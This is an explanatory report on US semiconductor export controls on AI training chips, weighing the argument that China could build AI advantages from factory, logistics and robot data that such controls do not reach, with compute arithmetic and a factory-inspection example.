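# Do semiconductor export controls on training compute prevent advantages built on industrial and physical-economy data?

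## What the chip controls restrict, and the claim that they miss industrial data

Semiconductor export controls require a company to obtain a government licence before it sells certain chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries or customers. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the processors that developers use to train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly to keep Chinese companies from training such models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

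In March 2026, Ngor Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued in *Two Loops* (2026) that Chinese companies are gathering data from factories, logistics networks and robots on a scale that other countries would struggle to match. Luong argued that these data could give China an advantage in AI that limits on chips would not affect. Much of the argument depends on how much of the restricted hardware a company needs for each kind of AI work.

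### Training, fine-tuning and inference

An AI model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. To train the model, developers run it on examples, measure how far its output is from the desired output, adjust the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. The examples are the data, and the program's design and the procedure for adjusting its values are the algorithms. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

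American labs have built their strategy on scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time, known as frontier models, are therefore usually the ones trained with the most compute. For 2025, Luong gives training compute of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, from the American company xAI, and 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max, from China's Alibaba. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second, roughly the American threshold, would need almost 1,600 years at full speed to do the arithmetic for Qwen3-Max. Developers finish in months by running thousands of chips side by side, so they care about the connections between chips as well as the chips themselves.

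Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset, and it usually takes far less arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for language models puts training at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take a model with 7 billion parameters and a specialised dataset of 100 million tokens. The job comes to 6 × 7 billion × 100 million, or about 4 × 10^18 operations, and the same single chip could finish it in around four hours at its theoretical peak. Real jobs run well below the peak, so call it half a day. Qwen3-Max took more than three million times as much. (Some fine-tuning is much heavier than this, and the gap narrows for developers who adapt very large models on very large datasets.)

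Inference, or running a trained model, takes about two operations per parameter for each token as a rule of thumb. For the model above, that is 14 billion operations per token, and a processor far below the American threshold can perform that calculation many times a second. Speed often depends more on how quickly the chip can move the parameters out of memory than on arithmetic. A company that serves hundreds of millions of chatbot users still needs a great many advanced chips for inference, but a camera that checks parts on one production line does not.

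### How the rules define a restricted chip

The definition sits in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the American list of goods whose export can require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), set out the entry in full. It rests on two measures. One is total processing performance, or TPP:

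TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the 2 in the formula counts these steps as separate operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 600 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers. AI chips generally run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this. If a chip's TPP still differs between number formats, the highest value counts. If the chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

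The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip made with an advanced (non-planar) transistor design. It covers small but efficient chips, which a buyer could otherwise order in larger numbers to reach the same total performance.

| TPP | Performance density | Chip made or marketed for data centres | Chip for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
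| 4,800 or more | any | upper tier | upper tier, but licence exceptions are available |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | upper tier | outside the entry |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | lower tier, licence exceptions available | outside the entry |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | lower tier, licence exceptions available | outside the entry |

A licence exception lets an exporter that meets set conditions ship without an individual licence. A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,000 on 800 square millimetres has a density of 5, which puts it in the lower tier. If the designer fits the same performance on 600 square millimetres, the density rises to 6.7 and the chip moves to the upper tier. If the company designs and markets that chip for something other than data centres, such as a robot or a car, the entry does not cover it. The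 rules therefore deliberately restrict hardware for physical machines less than hardware for data centres. A separate paragraph of the entry covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers stack beside AI processors.

These figures are still in force. A 2026 amendment in the Federal Register moved a deadline in a note about chip designers from 13 April to 31 December 2026 but did not change the performance thresholds. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis of the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no changes to them either.

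### From 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the original rule on 7 October 2022. It covered the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's leading processors. Nvidia responded with two versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, in which it cut the speed of the link between processors from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). In October 2023 BIS closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which added total processing performance (TPP) and performance density to the test. Nvidia then designed the H20, a cut-down H100 with fast memory that suits inference. These responses show that designers can aim just below any numerical threshold, and that arithmetic performance alone is a poor guide to how well a chip serves trained models to users.

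From November 2023 the licence requirement also covered exports to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if the company's data centre was in a third country.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners faced no licensing, most other countries faced limits on total computing power per company, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial, meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse an application unless the applicant made an exceptional case. The rule also restricted the weights of the most advanced closed American models, those whose developers don't release the weights. BIS delayed the compliance date to give companies time to comment, and in May 2025, under the Trump administration,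 it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy on sales to China itself then loosened. In August 2025 BIS approved the H20 for China on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), went further and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200. The limits are a TPP under 21,000, more than four times the threshold in entry 3A090, and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Several conditions apply:

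- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, though it may do so by sample.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

The change applies only to direct exports from the United States. Chips that reach China through another country still face the presumption of denial.

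Two later measures dealt with Chinese companies abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had moved part of the 2023 requirement into the diffusion rule, and exporters had begun to ask whether the requirement had lapsed along with that rule. One of the two measures, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026), confirmed that it had not. A Chinese developer that could not buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia could still rent time on chips in someone else's data centre there.

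Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, in one data centre or across several that work as a unit. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, except where the customer belongs to an American company. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays.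 It also formally rescinds the diffusion rule, including its export classification for model weights. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" throughout to mean AI, following an executive order. The bureau said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule aims to align remote access with the existing controls on physical shipments.

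The new limit, a combined TPP of 12,000,000, equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold, or about 570 at the January ceiling. That amounts to 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that rate, training Qwen3-Max would take about 230 days at theoretical peak, and longer in practice. Training Grok 4 would take 21 years, while the fine-tuning job in the earlier example would take six seconds. A Chinese company can therefore stay under the limit and still rent far more computing power than it needs to adapt a small model.

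The November rule's stated purpose is to hinder the training of advanced models, though the Bureau of Industry and Security also mentions running them. A data centre that only serves a model to users still counts toward the limit. All these measures apply to chips, memory or the computing power that chips supply. None of them governs who may put sensors in a Chinese factory or what a company does with the recordings.

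### The argument of "Two Loops"

Luong describes two feedback loops. In the digital loop, Chinese labs publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, run and adapt. Developers around the world modify these models and publish the results, which the labs then build on. In the physical loop, companies use AI in factories, warehouses and robots, and the data from that work improve the AI. Luong claims that American controls address the digital loop, where frontier models are trained, but are poorly suited to the physical one.

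The argument begins with how easy it is to adapt an open model. A company that starts from a capable published model can have its own version in days, whereas building one from scratch would take months. Luong's best example is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to write captions for videos. In late 2025 the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models. Developers had by then uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models to the site, though that number includes merged and compressed copies as well as newly trained versions. It is good evidence that adaptation is easy and common, but not that the adapted models are doing useful work in factories.

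The chip controls affect the physical loop indirectly and with a delay, only through the base models that others adapt. Training those models takes the restricted chips, so a control that slowed Chinese labs would in time slow the improvement of the models available to Chinese factories. But it could not withdraw models already published, and Chinese companies can also build on the American open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 and Nvidia released in March 2026.

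The next step in the argument is that deployment yields data that nobody can collect from the internet, such as recordings from cameras and sensors on a production line. This part of the argument is stronger now that public text is running out. Luong cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that leading American companies may exhaust the supply of high-quality public text for language models between 2026 and 2032. China has more factories than any other country and dense industrial networks. Its government has formally classed data as a factor of production since 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. Since 2023, Chinese accounting standards have let companies record qualifying data as assets on their balance sheets.

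Luong acknowledges that having the recordings somewhere in the country doesn't mean they can be used for training. Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data between companies, labelled data are scarce, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, wrote in April 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". I think the difficulty goes somewhat deeper than Luong acknowledges, because the same fact supports both sides of the argument.

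Factory owners have little reason to share their recordings, which they value because competitors cannot get them. If a thousand companies each improve a model on their own data, those improvements become a national advantage only if the data, or the models trained on it, move between companies. Some companies do share data. The Chinese robot makers AgiBot and Fourier, for example, have published training datasets.

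The data must then improve the models. Few dispute that they can, since fine-tuning exists for this purpose, but how much they help, and for how long, is much less clear. A model learns very little from the ten-thousandth image of the same correct weld, but may learn a lot from a rare image of a faulty one. Luong supports this step with a single factory in Guangdong and does not measure how performance rises as deployments multiply, so the claim that the advantage compounds remains a hypothesis.

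The last claim is that the cycle needs few advanced chips. Luong relies on a position paper in which Nvidia researchers argued that small models can handle most of the routine steps in software agents, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. The arithmetic of fine-tuning a small inspection model also supports the claim. But software agents are not robots, and a model that sorts good parts from bad ones is much simpler than one that controls a pair of hands in an unfamiliar room. The claim could therefore hold for some industrial uses but not others.

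Luong concludes that even successful controls on training compute "may not prevent" China from building advantages rooted in its physical economy. This is compatible with the controls achieving their intended purpose, and Luong says outright that they limit China's ability to match American training. Luong also argues that US policy could be aiming at the wrong layer of the competition if small, specialised, open models turn out to matter most for industry. The available adoption figures do little to settle whether they will. Microsoft put AI use at 16.3 percent in China and 28.3 percent in the United States in the second half of 2025, but its coverage of China was weaker, and Luong notes that nobody has a standard way to measure deployment in manufacturing or logistics.

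### Three questions for each case

The steps of the argument can hold in one industry and fail in another, so it makes sense to test them by asking the same three questions about each use.

1. Which input is scarce? The scarce input is the one that holds the developer back, so that a little more of it would produce a better model or a wider deployment. It may be compute, but it may also be data, skilled people, customers or a mechanical part.
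2. Does a chip control reach that input, either directly or through something that depends on it, such as an open model that a lab trained on restricted chips?
3. Is there a substitute? A developer may be able to replace what a control withholds. A government may have another control point, a stage in building or using AI at which it can grant or refuse access, such as data access, deployment or manufacturing inputs. In that case one has to ask what a control there would require.

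An invented example shows why scarcity comes first. A robot company records 1,000 hours of its machines at work each month, and one chip can process 100 hours of recordings a month. The company owns 50 chips. It needs ten of them, and the other 40 stand idle. Now an export control leaves it with 20 chips. Nothing changes, because it still needs only ten. A year later the company has more robots in the field and records 5,000 hours a month. With its original 50 chips it could have used every hour. With 20 it can use 2,000, and the control that had no effect now costs it three-fifths of its data. In symbols:

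hours used per month = the smaller of (hours recorded) and (100 × number of chips)

The control was useless in its first year, though it may have an effect later. The delay can also weaken the control, because it has given the company a year to look for other chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that some participants in the American debate argue that the controls encourage China to make its own chips.

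The example simplifies by treating recordings and chips as separate inputs. Developers can, to some extent, use compute to make up for missing data. They can train on simulated robots in a simulated warehouse, or use a world model, which is trained to predict how a physical scene will change, to generate new scenes from a smaller set of real ones. Where these methods work well, chip controls constrain a developer even when real recordings are the scarce input. Luong holds that no amount of synthetic data can replicate what deployment provides. If that claim is too strong, the physical loop depends more on advanced chips than the example suggests.

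## Frontier language models: where chip controls bind

The chip controls are aimed at frontier language models, for which computing power is the scarce input. By Luong's figures for 2025, Grok 4 took about 33 times as much training compute as Qwen3-Max. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the compute used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a 33-fold difference amounts to nearly two and a half years. This comparison covers only two models, but chip counts also suggest a gap in computing power.

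### How much computing power China has

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also counted computing power by owner, leaving out smuggled chips, and found that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025.

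Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about two million. Epoch estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electricity capacity that OpenAI alone has around 1.7 million.

The difference also shows at single sites, which matter because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both sites ran at a third of their peak 16-bit speed, and chips in two separate zones of the Huawei campus could work as one machine, the Huawei site could do the arithmetic for Qwen3-Max in about a week and for Grok 4 in about seven months. Colossus 2 would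 need about two weeks for Grok 4. A Chinese lab could therefore probably train a model of that size on domestic chips, but its American rival could do about fourteen such training runs in the same time.

### What Huawei can add

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast on 8-bit numbers as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at under 4 percent of Nvidia's total. The upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range is 6 percent.

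Other estimates are mostly lower. McGuire estimated under 3 percent on middling assumptions, and *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cited 1 to 2 percent of American output. Tom's Hardware rates one version of the Ascend 950 above the H100, probably because the Ascend can use 4-bit numbers, which the H100 doesn't handle natively. At 4 bits, the Ascend is about as fast as an H100 at 8 bits.

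The immediate obstacle for Huawei is high-bandwidth memory, as Epoch's breakdown of the 2026 output shows.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower conventional memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

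Chinese firms stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times the domestic supply in 2028, the share would rise only to about 11 percent. By then Chinese memory makers should have expanded, and the weakness of Huawei's chips will hold it back more than the supply of memory. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

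Both limits depend on countries other than the United States. Feith calls chipmaking equipment possibly the most important export-control issue and complains that Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China tools, parts and servicing. Park (2026) likewise argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the controls' effect depends on how supply is spread around the world.

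Having the chips does not guarantee a successful training run, either. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei hardware, Huawei sent its own engineers, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Training on Chinese chips may have improved since then. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, although Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

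### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models trail by much less than one would expect from the compute gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag of open models at about four months on Epoch's capabilities index and 4.4 months on the length of task a model can complete. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, put the lag of Chinese models in general at about half a year.

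These figures probably understate the gap with the best American systems, because outsiders can only test what a company releases. Lohn pointed out in April that Anthropic's Mythos was not available for testing. Any single benchmark can also mislead, because its makers design it around what models find hard at the time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem at length in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, but still judge that two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

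How much of the lag comes from chips? The best American open-weight model on Raschka's chart, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi, and Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can pay for. Clearly a developer can trail for other reasons. Money is one of them: China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch, and would struggle to match American spending even in an open market. (McGuire thinks that causation mostly runs the other way, and that Chinese cloud companies invest little because they can't get the chips.)

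The effect of the controls could be larger than the current lag of three to six months, because Chinese labs might be level or ahead if they had been able to buy chips freely since 2022. The gap did narrow during three years of tightening restrictions, as an argument in Lawfare points out, but it might have narrowed faster or closed without them. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently, in McGuire's account, in the technical paper for its V3.2 model. A lab has some incentive to blame its shortfalls on the controls, but doing so also reveals a weakness to customers and investors. Restricted access to chips probably accounts for a good part of the lag, though nobody has a credible way to say how many weeks.

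### Diverted chips, rented chips and copied answers

Chinese developers lag by months despite a 33-fold gap in compute, partly because they use their computing power efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's results to better memory management and synthetic data. Chinese developers also get help from abroad, by three routes.

Epoch estimates that smugglers and intermediaries diverted between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The range is wide because diversion is hard to observe directly. Trade statistics give some independent evidence of it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, November 2026) describes purchases by universities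 that the United States has barred from buying such goods.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, changed his position on chip smuggling in early December 2026. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026, he no longer denied that smuggling had occurred, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), written by its Republican majority. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China through diversion, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). Two days after the interview, Huang said publicly to a Senate committee that computers with Nvidia chips may have been smuggled into China, according to EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Says Computers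 Carrying NVIDIA Chips May Have Reached China* (2026).

It remains in dispute how many chips went to China and whether Nvidia knew. Huang maintains that the company complied with the law and never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American investigators suspect of routing chips to China. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, and Huang said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips. No charges were public at the start of December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

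The second route is renting chips, which was generally legal until the November 2026 rule, so Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. The amount rented is very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million. Even the lower bound matches the median estimate for smuggling. In January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to control remote access, as Tech Policy Press reported, and the November rule partly overlaps with that bill. But a licence requirement at the data centre depends on how well the operator knows its customers, and ChinaTalk argues that enforcement needs some kind of identity check on whoever rents the chips.

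Finally, developers can learn from a rival's stronger model through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. The answers carry some of what the stronger model learned, so the copier needs less compute to reach a similar level. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of doing this. Lohn told the commission that it is uncertain whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. The accusers compete with the developers they accuse, and it is unclear how much of Chinese progress comes from copying. Because someone else must first train the stronger model, distillation can shorten a lag but is unlikely to produce a lead on its own.

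Chip controls don't directly restrict distillation. Restricting it would require controlling access to the American models, but a company that sells answers to millions of customers can't easily tell which of them are collecting training data.

### Whether the controls work

Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, told senators that the controls are having an effect. Chinese executives complain of shortages, Chinese brokers work hard to smuggle chips, and Huawei is falling further behind. McGuire estimated that Nvidia's best chip was five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful in 2027. Epoch's more recent estimate for 2027 is about the same. On McGuire's numbers, loosening the rules would undo much of this effect. Selling China three million H200s in a single year would give it more computing power than its own annual chip production could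 provide until 2028 or 2029. Since an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, those chips would also more than double the two million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025.

Daniel Castro draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026). He is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute whose supporters include corporations. Five years ago, he writes, Nvidia dominated the Chinese market, and Chinese developers wrote their software for its chips. He argues that the controls made this dependence look dangerous, so Chinese companies turned to Huawei, which used the protected market to expand research and production. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would take about half of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026.

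Much of this disagreement arises because Castro measures Huawei's share of the Chinese market, while Feith and McGuire measure total computing power. Huawei can win half of its home market and still fall further behind Nvidia, because its competition there has largely gone. Total computing power is the better measure for the stated purpose of the controls, and Feith and McGuire have the stronger evidence on it. Market share matters more for Nvidia's revenue and for how much influence Washington will have over Chinese developers in ten years.

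Feith responds to the charge that the controls backfire by arguing that China pursues self-reliance anyway. China also built up solar panels, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail, none of which faced comparable American controls. That is a fair point about motive, but the controls could still speed up the effort. Epoch describes how they might. Nvidia's software is good partly because frontier labs push it to its limits and report what breaks. As the controls push Chinese labs to use Huawei chips, Huawei is starting to get similar reports. So far the effect is small, since Huawei's software is years behind and Chinese labs still prefer Nvidia when they can get it.

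In early 2026, the Chinese government was restricting Chinese labs' access to chips of the H200's class at least as much as the American government was. The US began to allow applications to sell the H200 to China in January, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold none there by 24 February. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March and then paused production while it waited for import approval from Beijing. In late April, the US commerce secretary told the Senate that China had still bought none. Castro sees such resistance as a sign that China now values independence more than American chips. McGuire had interpreted China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 as a bargaining tactic.

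Chatham House, the British think tank, argues that the controls limit China's resources but cannot be enough alone, because smuggling undermines them, better algorithms replace some of the hardware, and smaller models become more valuable as they spread through the economy. Supporters of the controls can best answer the argument about algorithms. Chinese labs publish many of their methods, and American labs can apply the same methods to far more chips. A shared efficiency gain helps the follower by reducing the compute needed to reach any given level of capability, but the developer with more chips stays ahead.

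Chatham House would also add thresholds on training compute, checks on who uses cloud computing, and limits on queries to frontier models. The query limits might hinder distillation. None of these measures would affect an open-weight model that a factory has already downloaded.

### What the delay means for factories

McGuire, a leading defender of the controls, accepts much of Luong's premise: he ranks China level with or ahead of the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The controls still affect Chinese factories by delaying the published models they adapt. If a Chinese lab finishes its next model three months late, the factory's upgrade also comes three months late. The factory cannot switch to the best American models, because their developers do not offer them in China and Chinese censors block them.

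A company that loses access to new Chinese models can still download an American open-weight model. By Raschka's figures, the Chinese model Kimi trails the frontier by 93 days and the American model Ergo by 177, so the switch would set the company back by roughly 84 days. As long as American companies keep publishing their models and improving them at the present pace, slowing the Chinese labs can therefore set Chinese industry back by about three months in general model quality. That is a small loss for a factory that needs a year to install cameras and connect them to its machines. The loss may be even smaller, because general benchmarks barely measure skills such as recognising a scratched casting. Robot makers also start from published models, but they have to train them further to turn language and images into movement.

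A published model still needs chips to run on. Running a language model starts with prefill, which processes the whole prompt at once and takes a lot of arithmetic. Decode then generates the answer one token at a time and depends more on memory speed. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where slower memory does less harm, and keeps its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which handles decode. On Epoch's assumed prices, a dollar spent on a 950DT buys about as much memory speed as a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300, but less than a third of the arithmetic. Huawei's chips are therefore more competitive for running models than for training them.

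Measured by memory speed, the chips that Huawei can make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory still come to only 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. The effect on a user depends on the size of the model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and a company would need at least eleven Huawei 950DT chips with 96 gigabytes each, costing roughly $220,000 in total, just to hold it. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 7 gigabytes and fits on one chip, or on far cheaper hardware beside the production line. The shortage thus limits services that run very large models for millions of people, and Chinese labs have to divide the same chips between those services and their next training run.

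Users abroad are less affected because they run Chinese open-weight models on their own hardware. Lohn notes that major American companies do this to keep sensitive data in-house. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. The digital loop that Luong describes can therefore continue even when chips are short in China.

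Castro also claims, without giving a figure, that much of China's computing power is unused. This could be true even though Chinese labs complain of shortages. A frontier training run needs thousands of fast chips in one place, so older chips scattered across many half-empty data centres are of little use for it. Those chips could still run small inspection or planning models well. If the idle capacity is of that kind, the controls would constrain factories even less than the national totals suggest.

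## Factory inspection and warehouse robots

Camera inspection is the clearest example of the industrial AI that Luong describes, and the easiest to quantify. A plant needs very little computing power for it but a great many labelled pictures, and the dispute is about whether those pictures ever give a country an advantage.

### An inspection model, from the first picture to retraining

A hypothetical plant makes 10,000 metal castings a day, five of them defective. Cameras above the conveyor photograph every casting. Inspectors mark each crack, pore and scratch in thousands of the pictures, but they first have to agree on how deep a scratch must be to count as a defect, which adds time. An engineer then downloads an open-weight vision model, fine-tunes it on the marked pictures and installs it on a small computer beside the line. The model gives every new casting a score, and a mechanical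 arm pushes the suspicious ones into a tray for a person to check.

The model's mistakes then become new training data. Suppose it catches 98 percent of the defective castings and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones. On an ordinary day it flags about 105 castings, of which only five are defective. The person at the tray corrects the other hundred within hours, so every day the engineer gets a hundred new pictures of harmless marks that look like cracks. After retraining, false alarms should become rarer. The model also misses a defective casting about once every ten days. Missed cracks do more damage than false alarms, but the plant learns of them only if a later test or a customer finds the fault, perhaps months later.

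### The computing power this takes

A model of this type cuts each picture into patches and treats every patch as a token. At 1,000 tokens per picture, a million pictures make a billion tokens, and so do 10,000 pictures that the model sees a hundred times each. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives:

6 × 3 billion × 1 billion = 1.8 × 10^19 operations

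Grok 4 took about 28 million times as much. A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) just under 1,600 falls outside entry 3A090 and performs about 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In the table, such a chip is assumed to run at a third of its peak speed, which is realistic for a small team.

| Task | Operations | Time on one unrestricted chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the inspection model | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6 days |
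| Inspecting 10,000 castings a day for a year | 2.2 × 10^19 | 8 days |
| Training a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch on 36 trillion tokens | 6.5 × 10^23 | 620 years |
| Training Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 | 14,000 years |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 475,000 years |

Eight of these chips would finish the fine-tuning in less than a day. Memory is more likely than speed to be the limit. Full fine-tuning takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 48 gigabytes here, and many cheap processors have less. Engineers usually solve this by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small set of added ones.

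On the line, each picture takes about 6 trillion operations. A processor with a peak of 10 trillion operations a second, a thirtieth of the American threshold, would need about two seconds per picture if it ran at a third of its peak. A casting arrives every six seconds during a 16-hour working day. Many plants would use a much smaller model anyway.

The total compute needed is small even for a whole country. China's industry ministry wants to upgrade the industrial networks of at least 50,000 enterprises by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China unveils plan to deepen integration of industrial internet, AI* (2026). If each enterprise fine-tuned a model of this size every month, together they would use about 1.1 × 10^25 operations a year, less than Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. China also has spare capacity for this work. Luong notes that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where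 local governments had offered cheap power, were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

The controls could still affect the open model that the engineer downloads. A Chinese lab could train a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch, on as many tokens as Qwen3-Max, in about a month at a data centre just under the November rule's limit, again at a third of peak speed. But it might lack a good large model to distil into the small one, as DeepSeek did with its large R1 model to make its small reasoning models. A shortage of chips for large models can therefore leave the factory with a somewhat worse model to fine-tune.

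For this kind of work, the plant is less likely to run short of computing power than of pictures of real defects, inspectors' time to label them, or engineers who understand both the model and the machines.

### One plant in Guangdong

Luong illustrates the cycle with a plant in Guangdong, the manufacturing province next to Hong Kong. Inspection with AI and 5G cameras reduced the plant's equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than 1 million renminbi (about $140,000) a year. The figures come from Huawei's *5G-A Powers All-Scenario IoT to Enable Intelligent Connections for All* (2025), a press release about a conference speech by the chief marketing officer of its wireless division.

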